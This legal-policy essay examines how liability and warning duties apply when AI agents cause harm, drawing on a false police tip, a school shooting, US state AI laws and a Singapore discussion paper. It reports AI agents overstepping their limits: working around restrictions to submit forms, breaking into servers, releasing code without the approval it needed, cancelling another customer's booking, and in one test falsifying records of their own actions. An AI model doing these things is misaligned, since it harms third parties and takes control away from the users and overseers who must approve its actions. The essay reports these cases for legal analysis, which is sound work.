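On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form on the site, saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The report also described a model that had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

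The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it, so the harm was slight. But Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police criticised Anthropic for leaving them uninformed for months. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent part of those 81 days following a false lead, and only Anthropic could have told them that it came from a model.

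Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, Anthropic then took at most 19 days to tell the police. That is still slow for a message that takes a few minutes to write, but a strict deadline for telling the police would have removed less than a quarter of the delay, while better monitoring could have removed most of it.

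Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Customers that use Claude in their own agents need to know about this tendency, whereas the police needed to know about one form. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a product on the market, so § 10 fits these customers much better than the police.

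In the hospital example, a persistent agent might make up a missing concentration so that a form requiring it will accept the order. Anthropic's public report could count as a warning to builders who read it, but because it is about false tips and government forms, it might not prompt them to check medicine orders.

### Tumbler Ridge: a dangerous user

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five children and an educator at a school, and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account for discussions of violence and banned it without telling the police, but she opened a second account.

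This case is relevant because an AI company had information about a danger to strangers and had to decide whether to pass it on. The danger came from a user, not a faulty agent, and the case involved no chain of agents. A product warning would not have helped the victims.

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker shot three times, sued first in British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the plan, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. Gebala's complaint alleges that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders chose only to close the account, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian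 mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). It also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting and seeks an order requiring the company to alert police when its systems identify someone who poses a real-world risk of violence, according to Newsday. No ruling on these claims is known.

OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for referral to the police. It described that threshold in April as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty.

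That threshold depends largely on the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 OpenAI could reasonably have said that nothing was about to happen. But requiring imminence excludes plans at an early stage, when the police would have the most time to intervene.

### Could the *Tarasoff* duty extend to AI companies?

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from other people's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) proposes extending it to AI companies. In the original case, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from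 Tarasoff, whom he later killed.

The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable person if they realise, or ought to realise, that there is a serious danger of a patient attacking that person. So telling the campus police did not automatically satisfy the doctors' duty to Tarasoff. A later California statute lets therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to disclose threats, and four that do neither.

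Lior argues that the duty to warn rests on special knowledge of a danger and a relationship with the person who poses it, and that AI companies may have both. Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for them than for therapists, because users of a general chatbot have weaker legal protection than patients. A claim based on this duty would be an ordinary negligence claim, so courts would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because software flagged the account and people then reviewed it.

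The objections are serious, and Lior sets out most of them. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's moderators may have no clinical training. Users often discuss violence without naming anyone, so it may be unclear whom to warn. A chatbot company also holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist treats, and a broad duty could lead it to search all those conversations and hand the results to governments.

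A calculation with invented figures shows how many false alarms there could be. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. If human reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags and keep 90 per cent of the true ones, about 100 innocent people and 81 dangerous ones remain. It might be defensible to send the police these reviewed cases, though not all the original flags.

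Lior therefore favours a narrow duty, limited to conversations that automated systems have flagged. However, a company could avoid this duty by not monitoring at all. Lior thinks courts would reject such wilful blindness, though it would be harder to prove than a decision to ignore a flag. Eric Goldman, who also criticised the *Garcia* ruling, objects to the Tumbler Ridge suits for different reasons. He told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and questioned whether lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech.

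Even if courts accept Lior's argument, it would change little for faulty agents. Therapists need a special rule because their patients are independent people. A company that runs a dangerous agent is responsible for its own conduct, so ordinary negligence may already require it to act. *Tarasoff* is most useful for agent chains in its treatment of the campus police. If a company tells an authority about a danger and the authority does nothing, the company may still have to warn the person at risk.

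### Deadlines for telling the state

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". They must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the statute requires them to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Neither law requires developers to tell the companies or people affected by an incident.

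Both laws also leave out many incidents. KQED reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it injured nobody and happened during a safety evaluation. That is probably right, but the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the developer was not running a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, which might count as such deception. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like these. European law has separate deadlines, and the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki episode.

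Even if both laws had applied, neither would have brought Hugging Face an earlier warning. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. A 72-hour limit would have given it until 23 July, and a 15-day limit until 4 August. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to discover incidents sooner, and in both the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases the company was slow to notice what its agents had done. The "should know" standard in warning cases is stricter in this respect.

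California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The victim of an attack by AI agents may therefore have a legal duty to tell its own users, while the company that ran the agents has no equivalent duty to tell the victim.

The overdose in the hospital example would probably not be a critical safety incident either. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes injury, but a model's omission of a number from an order is a mistake, not a loss of control. If the developer reported it anyway, the state office would be one more intermediary, and SB 53 does not require the office to pass the warning on to the hospital.

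## Singapore's test case: disclosures and disclaimers along the chain

A group in Singapore has analysed a hypothetical case in which an agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened the group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a discussion paper that summarises their discussions and makes no policy recommendations. The members were not speaking for their institutions. IMDA's guidance on using agents is in a separate document, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) lists both.

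### Alice's assistant

In the invented case, Company Y builds a personal assistant that operates a web browser. Its terms of use allow everyday tasks, such as restaurant bookings, and forbid illegal ones. They also state that the user is responsible for whatever the assistant does and that the assistant may occasionally do something unexpected.

Alice gives the assistant a link to a document containing her name, phone number and card details. A cloud provider, Z, stores the document. Whenever she sets a task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

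One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the assistant cannot open the document with her details and breaks into Z's servers to get them. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves.

In its written reasoning, the assistant categorized the break-in as a high-impact action that would normally need Alice's permission. But she was asleep, and the class might soon be full. The working group also heard about a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering had to approve the change but was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way to release it without him.

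### What each party controlled

To work out which precautions each party should have taken, the group started with what each one controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What it might have had to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on harmful output | Gaps in following instructions, how often the model asks for human confirmation, and the limits of its safeguards |
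| Tool provider | The software that operates the browser, and access to it | The limits of any safeguards it should have added |
| Agent builder (Y) | The agent's standing instructions, its tools and its approval features | The risks that remained after testing |
| User (Alice) | The task, her own instructions and how closely she watched | Nothing suggested |
| Cloud provider (Z) | Its own security, but very little about the agent | Nothing suggested |

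The model developer's disclosures could be the most useful, because some of them can include numbers. Suppose the developer's tests show that the model asks for permission before 98 per cent of high-impact actions. If an assistant attempts three such actions a week, about three a year will go ahead without permission. A builder that knew this figure might decide not to rely on the model to ask for permission.

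The tool provider has a strong defence because the tool clicked where the model chose, as its designers intended. The group thought the provider's responsibility might depend on how the break-in happened. For example, if the agent had gone through a website already known to be harmful, the provider could perhaps have blocked it.

Y could have tested whether the agent followed instructions and avoided illegal actions, added safeguards if the results were poor, and given users a way to approve actions. It would also have had to disclose the remaining risks, but its only disclosure in the example is the sentence in its terms of use.

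The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had already told the assistant to ask first. If the assistant's written reasoning is accurate, better instructions would probably have made no difference, though IMDA cautions that such reasoning does not always reflect why a model acted. Alice could have watched the assistant work, but the group worried that constant monitoring would be a heavy burden.

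Z had taken industry-standard security measures. If it hadn't, its carelessness might have reduced its compensation and exposed it to claims from the people whose documents leaked. The group also asked whether services should take special precautions against agents that use them, such as tests that only humans can pass. The answer might depend on whether the service knew about the agents or wanted their business.

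### Did anyone owe the cloud provider a duty of care?

Under Singapore's law of negligence, a duty of care depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the claimant and defendant had a close enough relationship (called proximity), and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably harm Z and the people whose documents it stored. Proximity was the harder question because Y had no direct relationship with Z, and if Y owed Z a duty anyway, it might owe one to the whole world.

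Some points favour a duty. Companies intend people to use their agents on a large scale, and customers often expect the companies to keep fixing security flaws. Some members also argued that companies with more control over an agent are closer to its potential victims. However, these points do not establish where the duty would end.

The duty could be limited to services that a user has connected to the agent. Alice gave the assistant a link to Z, so Y could have known before the break-in that her agent depended on Z's service. This limit would distinguish Z from every other business with a website, but it would not help the people whose documents leaked.

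Under American law, the economic loss rule would probably block Z's claim because Z lost only money. Z presumably has a contract with Alice, but she had the least technical control over the agent and probably could not pay for the damage.

### A disclosure that is also a disclaimer

A disclosure informs someone of a risk, whereas a disclaimer is meant to shift legal responsibility for it. One sentence in Y's terms serves as both. It is broad enough to cover almost anything as a disclaimer, but it is nearly useless to Alice as a disclosure because it doesn't describe what the assistant might do or how to prevent it.

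The group acknowledged that makers of general-purpose agents have difficulty knowing which risks to mention, beyond a general statement that agents can be unpredictable, because people use these agents in so many ways. But every company in a chain can make that statement and leave the next one to accept the risk. Members asked whether disclaimers should have to "stop" at some point, so that a company could not avoid responsibility for an outcome by stating that it was possible. Otherwise, most of the risk could end up with consumers, who have little power to negotiate.

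In the hospital example, the model developer could easily tell the agent builder only that its model "may produce errors". The builder might then tell the hospital that its agent "may act unexpectedly", and the hospital might add a line to its orders asking the wholesaler to check them. Each would have warned the next, but only the developer would know about the missing concentrations. The developer has measured this risk, so the difficulty of choosing which risks to mention is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

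A general warning might even count against the company that gave it. Some members suggested that companies already know agents are unpredictable, and so have foreseen and accepted the risk. The test in negligence law is generally whether a company could foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. For example, a company using a trading agent might not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but would expect that it could lose money.

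However, the group thought that breaking into a server was arguably an extreme step for a booking assistant, and that "something unexpected" is not a defined type of harm. A vague notice therefore gives users little information and may do little to prove what the company foresaw. A specific notice would inform users better but would also be stronger evidence of what the company foresaw, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

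Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and a consumer protection law also restrict disclaimers in some cases. In Australia, AI suppliers often try to put the risk on end users through their standard terms, but it is unclear whether courts would enforce those terms, according to Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, writing for the law firm Wotton + Kearney. The group thought that a disclaimer might also narrow a company's duty of care, or help show that it had none. That argument seems much stronger against Alice, who accepted Y's terms, than against Z, which probably never saw them.

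For now, the group considered that companies should explain what their agents can and cannot do in language users understand. They should not exaggerate an agent's reliability and then rely on a broad disclaimer.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Even a specific warning may not be enough if the company could have removed the danger. Under comment l to § 2 of the Third Restatement, part of the drafters' explanation of the section, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk and warn about it. An adequate warning will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonable.

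The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle to a tyre explosion in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was leaning over a 16-inch tyre, fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim, when it exploded. A prominent label warned against ever combining those sizes and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he believed the sizes matched.

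He accepted that the warning was adequate but argued that a stronger wire in the edge of the tyre would have prevented the explosion. Competitors had adopted such a wire by the early 1980s, and the manufacturer began using it in similar tyres a year after making his. The court upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. It treated the warning as one factor in judging the design, while the dissenting justices thought the warning was enough to make the tyre reasonably safe.

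An illustration in the Restatement is closer to Alice's situation. A worker loses his balance on the back step of a moving rubbish lorry, and the machinery severs his foot. The lorry carries a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but a warning can't stop somebody from slipping. A warning could not have helped Alice at midnight either, because she was asleep.

Y might have prevented the break-in with an approval step outside the model that blocked certain actions until Alice pressed a button. Her own instruction worked only if the model followed it. With the approval step, though, Alice would have missed the class.

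Y could reply that such a step is easy to build for payments but hard for break-ins. The assistant works by clicking and typing, and a simple program may not be able to tell which clicks are part of an attack. That reply is reasonable if Y had no better option, but it would be less convincing if Y had given the assistant powers that a booking doesn't require, such as running its own code.

The principle does not apply everywhere. An older Restatement comment allowed a seller to assume that people would read and follow a warning, and treated a product as not defective if it was safe when they did. *Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) describes a jet ski case in which a federal appeals court relied on this comment to conclude that, under South Carolina law, an adequate warning defeats a claim over a dangerous design. Moore and Lewis object that the court overlooked the state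 supreme court's adoption of the Third Restatement's test for design defects. They add that safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard, or to guard against it if they can't remove it, and rely on a warning only when neither is possible.

Singapore's product liability laws are narrow and do not cover losses caused by AI. But negligence law could lead to a similar result. The group generally thought a company would fall short of reasonable care if it had inadequate safeguards in the area it controls.

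### The Australian gym class

In August 2026, ABC News reported a real case much like Alice's. An Australian man identified only as Andrew had asked his AI assistant, which ran on OpenClaw software, to book his gym classes. It got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, and told him it could not put the person back.

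Some people doubted Andrew's story because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, still used the news report in advice published on 11 August as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intention (ASD, 2026).

The losses were far smaller than in Alice's case, and the security was much weaker. Z had taken standard precautions, whereas the gym's booking system reportedly did not check whether a person was entitled to cancel someone else's booking, so the company that supplied the software would find it harder than Z to argue that it was blameless. Andrew was also awake and exchanging messages with his assistant, but the assistant still tried the removal on a real customer without asking him.

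Andrew later had the assistant email the software company about the flaw. This was sensible because the company could fix the flaw for every gym that used the system. The customer who lost a place needed a different message, probably from the gym, which could give the place back.

ASD advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to review and approve what the agents do. The first part of this advice has much the same weakness as Y's disclaimer. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so somebody could follow that part of the advice and still have Andrew's problem. The danger came from what the agent could do to the booking system, which a user cannot easily check.

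### Strict liability as an alternative

The group recognised that the break-in could have happened even if everybody in Alice's case had taken reasonable care. Z and the people whose documents leaked would then have to bear their own losses under negligence law, but they could claim compensation under strict liability.

In one version, the model developer, agent builder and deployer would share liability, and a victim could claim from any of them. The companies would then divide the cost, partly according to how much each controlled. Dividing it could take a long time, so the law could require one company to pay first, but the group thought it would be hard to decide which.

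Members who saw benefits in strict liability pointed out that victims would not have to trace a fault through a model's training, the agent's design and its settings. Companies would also have a reason to limit what their agents can do and to improve their safeguards.

Others worried about open-ended liability. Strict liability has traditionally applied to defective products and dangerous activities, where the scope of the risk is fairly clear, but harm from an agent can spread widely. Members disagreed about whether agents belong in the same category. Some saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about water that escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine. Others were wary of treating agents as "dangerous things".

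Critics also feared that users would become careless, and that companies would invest less in safety if careful and careless companies were equally liable. Other members replied that careful companies also release agents they know are unpredictable. The fear about investment seems overstated, because a company that prevents accidents has fewer to pay for.

As a compromise, the law could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers. It could also cap the amount a company must pay, or cover only victims within one or two links of the agent, which IMDA calls "one-hop" and "two-hop" limits. Suppose Z loses $200,000 and 1,000 people whose documents leaked lose $2,000 each, for a total of $2.2 million. If the links run from the agent to Z and then to those people, a one-link limit would compensate Z in full and give the others nothing. A cap of $500,000, shared in proportion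 to the losses, would pay everyone about 23% of what they lost.

In the hospital example, the wholesaler is one link from the hospital's agent and the patient is further away. A one-link limit would therefore exclude the patient who received the overdose.

The law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Anat Lior, who proposed extending the *Tarasoff* duty, suggested to Axios that courts could sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. The Singapore group discussed a similar idea, in which the law would presume certain facts unless the company disproved them. Such a presumption could help Z because Z has no access to Y's test results or the developer's training records.

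Strict liability would give the developer in the hospital example a financial reason to warn hospitals about the missing concentrations, since it might have to pay for any overdose. But the group expected that companies with more bargaining power could still use contracts to shift the cost to others. The developer might compensate the patient and then recover the full amount from a small builder that had agreed to cover such claims.

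## Colorado and the US Congress: a developer's duty to inform deployers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. Colorado has passed two laws on what developers must tell the deployers that use their systems. The first never took effect, and the second applies from 1 January 2027. Both define "developer" broadly enough to include most agent builders as well as the companies that train models.

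The two laws concern AI that influences important decisions about individuals, such as whether to hire them, insure them or lend them money. Neither law covers the hospital's stock agent, because ordering medicine is not a decision about an individual. The newer law also exempts Colorado hospitals that are subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

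Suppose the hospital uses another agent, running on the same model, to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The model developer's tests show that the model omits the nursing licence from 1 in 400 applications. If the hospital receives 4,000 applications a year, about ten qualified nurses will look unlicensed. Colorado's new law may require someone to warn the hospital about this fault, but it doesn't require a warning about the fault that causes an overdose.

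### The law that never took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using an AI system. It also required them to give deployers and other developers documents about the system's uses and limitations.

The law had a separate rule for discrimination that came to light later. The developer had to tell the state attorney general, and every deployer or other developer it knew to have the system, about the risk. It had to do so without unreasonable delay, and at most 90 days after

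1. its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, or
2. a deployer sent it a credible report that the system had caused discrimination.

Unlike the common-law duty, this post-sale duty to warn had a deadline and a list of recipients. But it would have covered the missing licences only if the fault hurt a protected group, for example because the model mostly dropped the licences of nurses who had trained abroad. Ninety days is also a long time for some dangers. In that period, a hospital that places fifty medicine orders a day would send about eleven without a concentration.

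Colorado's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the law's starting date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department then moved to intervene, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

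Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), though EPIC thought the repeal might leave xAI with little to sue over. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the law's starting date.

### What developers must now tell deployers

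The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to give each deployer

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them
- the system's known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using and monitoring the system, and for human review of its decisions
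- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

A deployer has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain to the person what part the AI played.

The developer must also notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to the system's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. It may put the details in public release notes, but only if it tells each deployer directly that it has published them. This direct notice is an improvement on the product card in *Sterling*, which doctors could easily overlook. Still, an email saying only that new release notes are available would probably satisfy this requirement, and a hospital might not read the notes.

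In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed detailed rules, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under this draft, a developer's disclosures must give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of the known limitations and risks. A statement that the model "may produce errors" would surely fail that test. The developer should also explain how to monitor the system, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate. In the nursing example, the developer could tell the hospital to compare the number of licences applicants submit with the number that reach the ranking. That check would reveal the fault even if the developer had never noticed it.

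The table compares the two laws' rules for developers.

| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations to disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Who receives the documents | Deployers and other developers | Deployers |
| Express duty to report a later discovery | Yes, for discrimination | No |
| Time limit for later notices | At most 90 days | "Within a reasonable time" |
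| Notice to the attorney general | Yes, for discrimination found later | No |

The change in the first row may matter most. A developer that never tests what its model drops at a hand-off doesn't know of the fault, so it has nothing to disclose under the new law. Failing to test did not excuse a developer under the 2024 law, and it does not under the "should know" standard in ordinary warning cases.

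### A new danger in an unchanged product

Suppose the developer discovers the licence fault in June 2027, months after the hospital began using the agent, and leaves the model as it is. SB 26-189 does not clearly say whether the developer must tell the hospital. The law defines a "material update" as an update, patch, release, revision or new version that is likely to affect the system's performance or intended use, so a test result does not count as one.

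The hospital's best argument rests on the developer's duty to give notice when the "limitations for" a system change. A developer must disclose known limitations from the start. A fault unknown in January has become a known limitation by June, so the list of known limitations has changed even though the software has not. The draft rules support this reading, because a document that omits a fault the developer knows about no longer gives deployers accurate expectations.

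The developer would answer that "limitations for" a system are the limits it places on use, such as a rule against ranking surgeons, and that these have not changed. It could add that the legislature repealed an express rule about discovered faults, presumably on purpose. But the old rule covered only discrimination and also required a report to the attorney general, so its repeal is weak evidence of whether legislators wanted deployers to hear of other faults.

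The hospital's reading seems better to me than the alternative only if one looks at the law's purpose.

Under the narrow reading, a developer would have to disclose every fault it knew of on the day of sale but none that it found a week later. This reading also perversely favors developers that leave such a fault alone, since they could argue that they need not tell anyone. Fixing the fault is probably a material update, which the developer must tell its deployers about.

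### Chains with several developers

In the nursing example, the agent builder is a developer under SB 26-189. The model developer is also a developer if it designed or marketed its model as a component of such systems, but not if someone built the model into one without the model developer's actual knowledge. If the Act covers it, the model developer owes documents only for uses it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for. A company that sells a general-purpose model and never mentions hiring would argue that it owes the hospital nothing.

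The new law also drops "other developers" from the list of those who must receive documents, so nothing in its text clearly requires the model developer to tell the builder about the missing licences.

The August draft rules would fill part of this gap. They define a "midstream developer" as a company that builds another company's covered system into its own and supplies the result to others. If its customer will configure the product further, the midstream developer must reasonably obtain the upstream developer's documents and make them available to the customer. The department's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models.

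This comes close to a duty to pass warnings along the chain, but if the law does not cover the model developer, there may be no documents to obtain. The draft doesn't specify how often the builder must look for new ones either, so a builder that collected the documents in January could miss a fault added in June. The department issued a revised draft in October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

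The law fits an agent chosen at run time even less well. Suppose the ranking agent finds a licence-checking agent in an open directory and relies on its answer. The company behind the checking agent may not actually know that its agent has become part of a hiring system, in which case it is not a developer and owes the hospital no documents. It is also unclear whether the builder has "integrated" an agent that it never selected. The hospital remains responsible for its decision, but it only has to give a rejected nurse the information that developers have supplied about the system and its data.

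The ranking agent could reduce this problem by stating in its first message that the answer will affect a hiring decision. It is unclear whether a company "actually knows" something that only its software has read, and the same difficulty arose over warnings to a hospital's agent. The hospital would be safer if it restricted its agent to companies that have already supplied their documents.

### Enforcement and contracts

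Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. This requirement expires in 2030 and does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. A developer that measured the licence fault and deliberately left it out of its documents would probably not get the 60 days.

A nurse who lost a job could not sue over the missing disclosure itself. But the law leaves product liability and other existing claims intact, even against a company that complies with it. The developer's documents may then be useful evidence, because a list of known limitations shows what the developer knew and when.

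The law restricts contracts only in discrimination cases. A court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. A clause that makes one company cover another company's liability for that company's own discriminatory acts is void, though the companies can still insure themselves. Holland & Knight (2026) said contracts with AI suppliers need immediate review because such clauses are now void.

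So a developer could not make the hospital pay for the developer's own discrimination against nurses. But this law would not stop a developer from making a small builder pay for an overdose, which is the kind of cost-shifting the Singapore group expected.

### The dispute over the narrower law

SB 26-189 passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed the 2024 law by only 41 to 22. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its effects on people.

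Businesses want even narrower rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the October draft's presumption that a deployer knows where its suppliers, and their suppliers, got personal data. Crenshaw argues that large deployers may be unable to trace every source, and that naming the sources could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. Crenshaw would require a deployer to name, at most, the company that supplied the data directly.

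That is a fair point about data, since a hospital cannot easily audit a broker it has never dealt with. The same limit would be riskier for warnings, which can be lost at any link in the chain.

Crenshaw also wants "knowing" and "repeated" violations defined as systemic or uncorrected ones. Under that definition, a developer that knowingly concealed a single fault might still get its 60 days. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding and wants at least a year before the rules apply.

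EPIC makes the opposite complaint. The new law removed the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It also removed the requirements for deployers to have risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and for reports to the attorney general. It exempts many of the organisations most likely to use these systems, and individuals cannot enforce it. According to EPIC, its lawyer Kara Williams testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

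The loss of the impact assessments may be the most serious of these changes for warnings. A deployer that had to assess its system every year would have had a reason to ask the developer what could go wrong, and the developer would have had to supply the information needed to answer. But EPIC is comparing the new law with one that nobody ever had to obey, and the new law's update notices are not limited to discrimination. If the broad reading of "limitations" is correct, the notices cover the missing licences, which the old 90-day rule probably did not.

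### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would go much further than Colorado's law by letting injured people sue AI developers in federal court. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Neither chamber appears to have passed it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

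The bill treats every AI system as a product, which would settle the question that divided the courts over chatbots and social media. It would cover the hospital's stock agent as well as its ranking agent. Its failure-to-warn test closely follows § 2(c) of the Third Restatement. A claimant would have to show that

1. reasonable instructions or warnings from the developer could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk,
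2. leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe,
3. the developer knew of the risk, or reasonably should have foreseen it, when the product left its control, and
4. the developer's lack of reasonable care over the warning caused the harm.

Unlike § 2(c), the test does not mention warnings that a predecessor in the chain could have given. Because of the third requirement, the bill also contains no express post-sale duty. A developer that discovered the dropped concentrations after supplying the model could argue that the model had already left its control. That argument works for a model that customers download, but it is much weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, which arguably never leaves the developer's control.

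The bill judges a warning by what "an ordinary user of the covered product" would know and understand, but it does not define "user". The ordinary user of a model may be a builder's engineer, who could make sense of a table of error rates, while the user of the finished agent is more likely to be the hospital's pharmacist, who needs to know which orders to check. The patient is not a user of either product. Developers do not have to warn of dangers that are open and obvious to users, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.

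The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove much of the economic loss rule's effect. But it lets federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, so a hospital company that threw away a wrong delivery has suffered harm the bill covers and may still be unable to sue. The drafters may not have intended this, since the heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

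### Deployers, waivers and intermediaries

Under the bill, a deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the product or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. A deployer that did neither can have the claim against it dismissed if the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place and may then try to recover the money from the developer.

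These rules give a deployer little reason to act on a warning. A hospital that ignores the developer's notice about the dropped concentrations has not modified the agent or used it for an unintended purpose, so the bill would not make it liable on those grounds. The patient would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

The agent builder is both the developer of its agent and a deployer of the model it uses, so it could be liable for failing to give its own warning even if it was blameless as a deployer.

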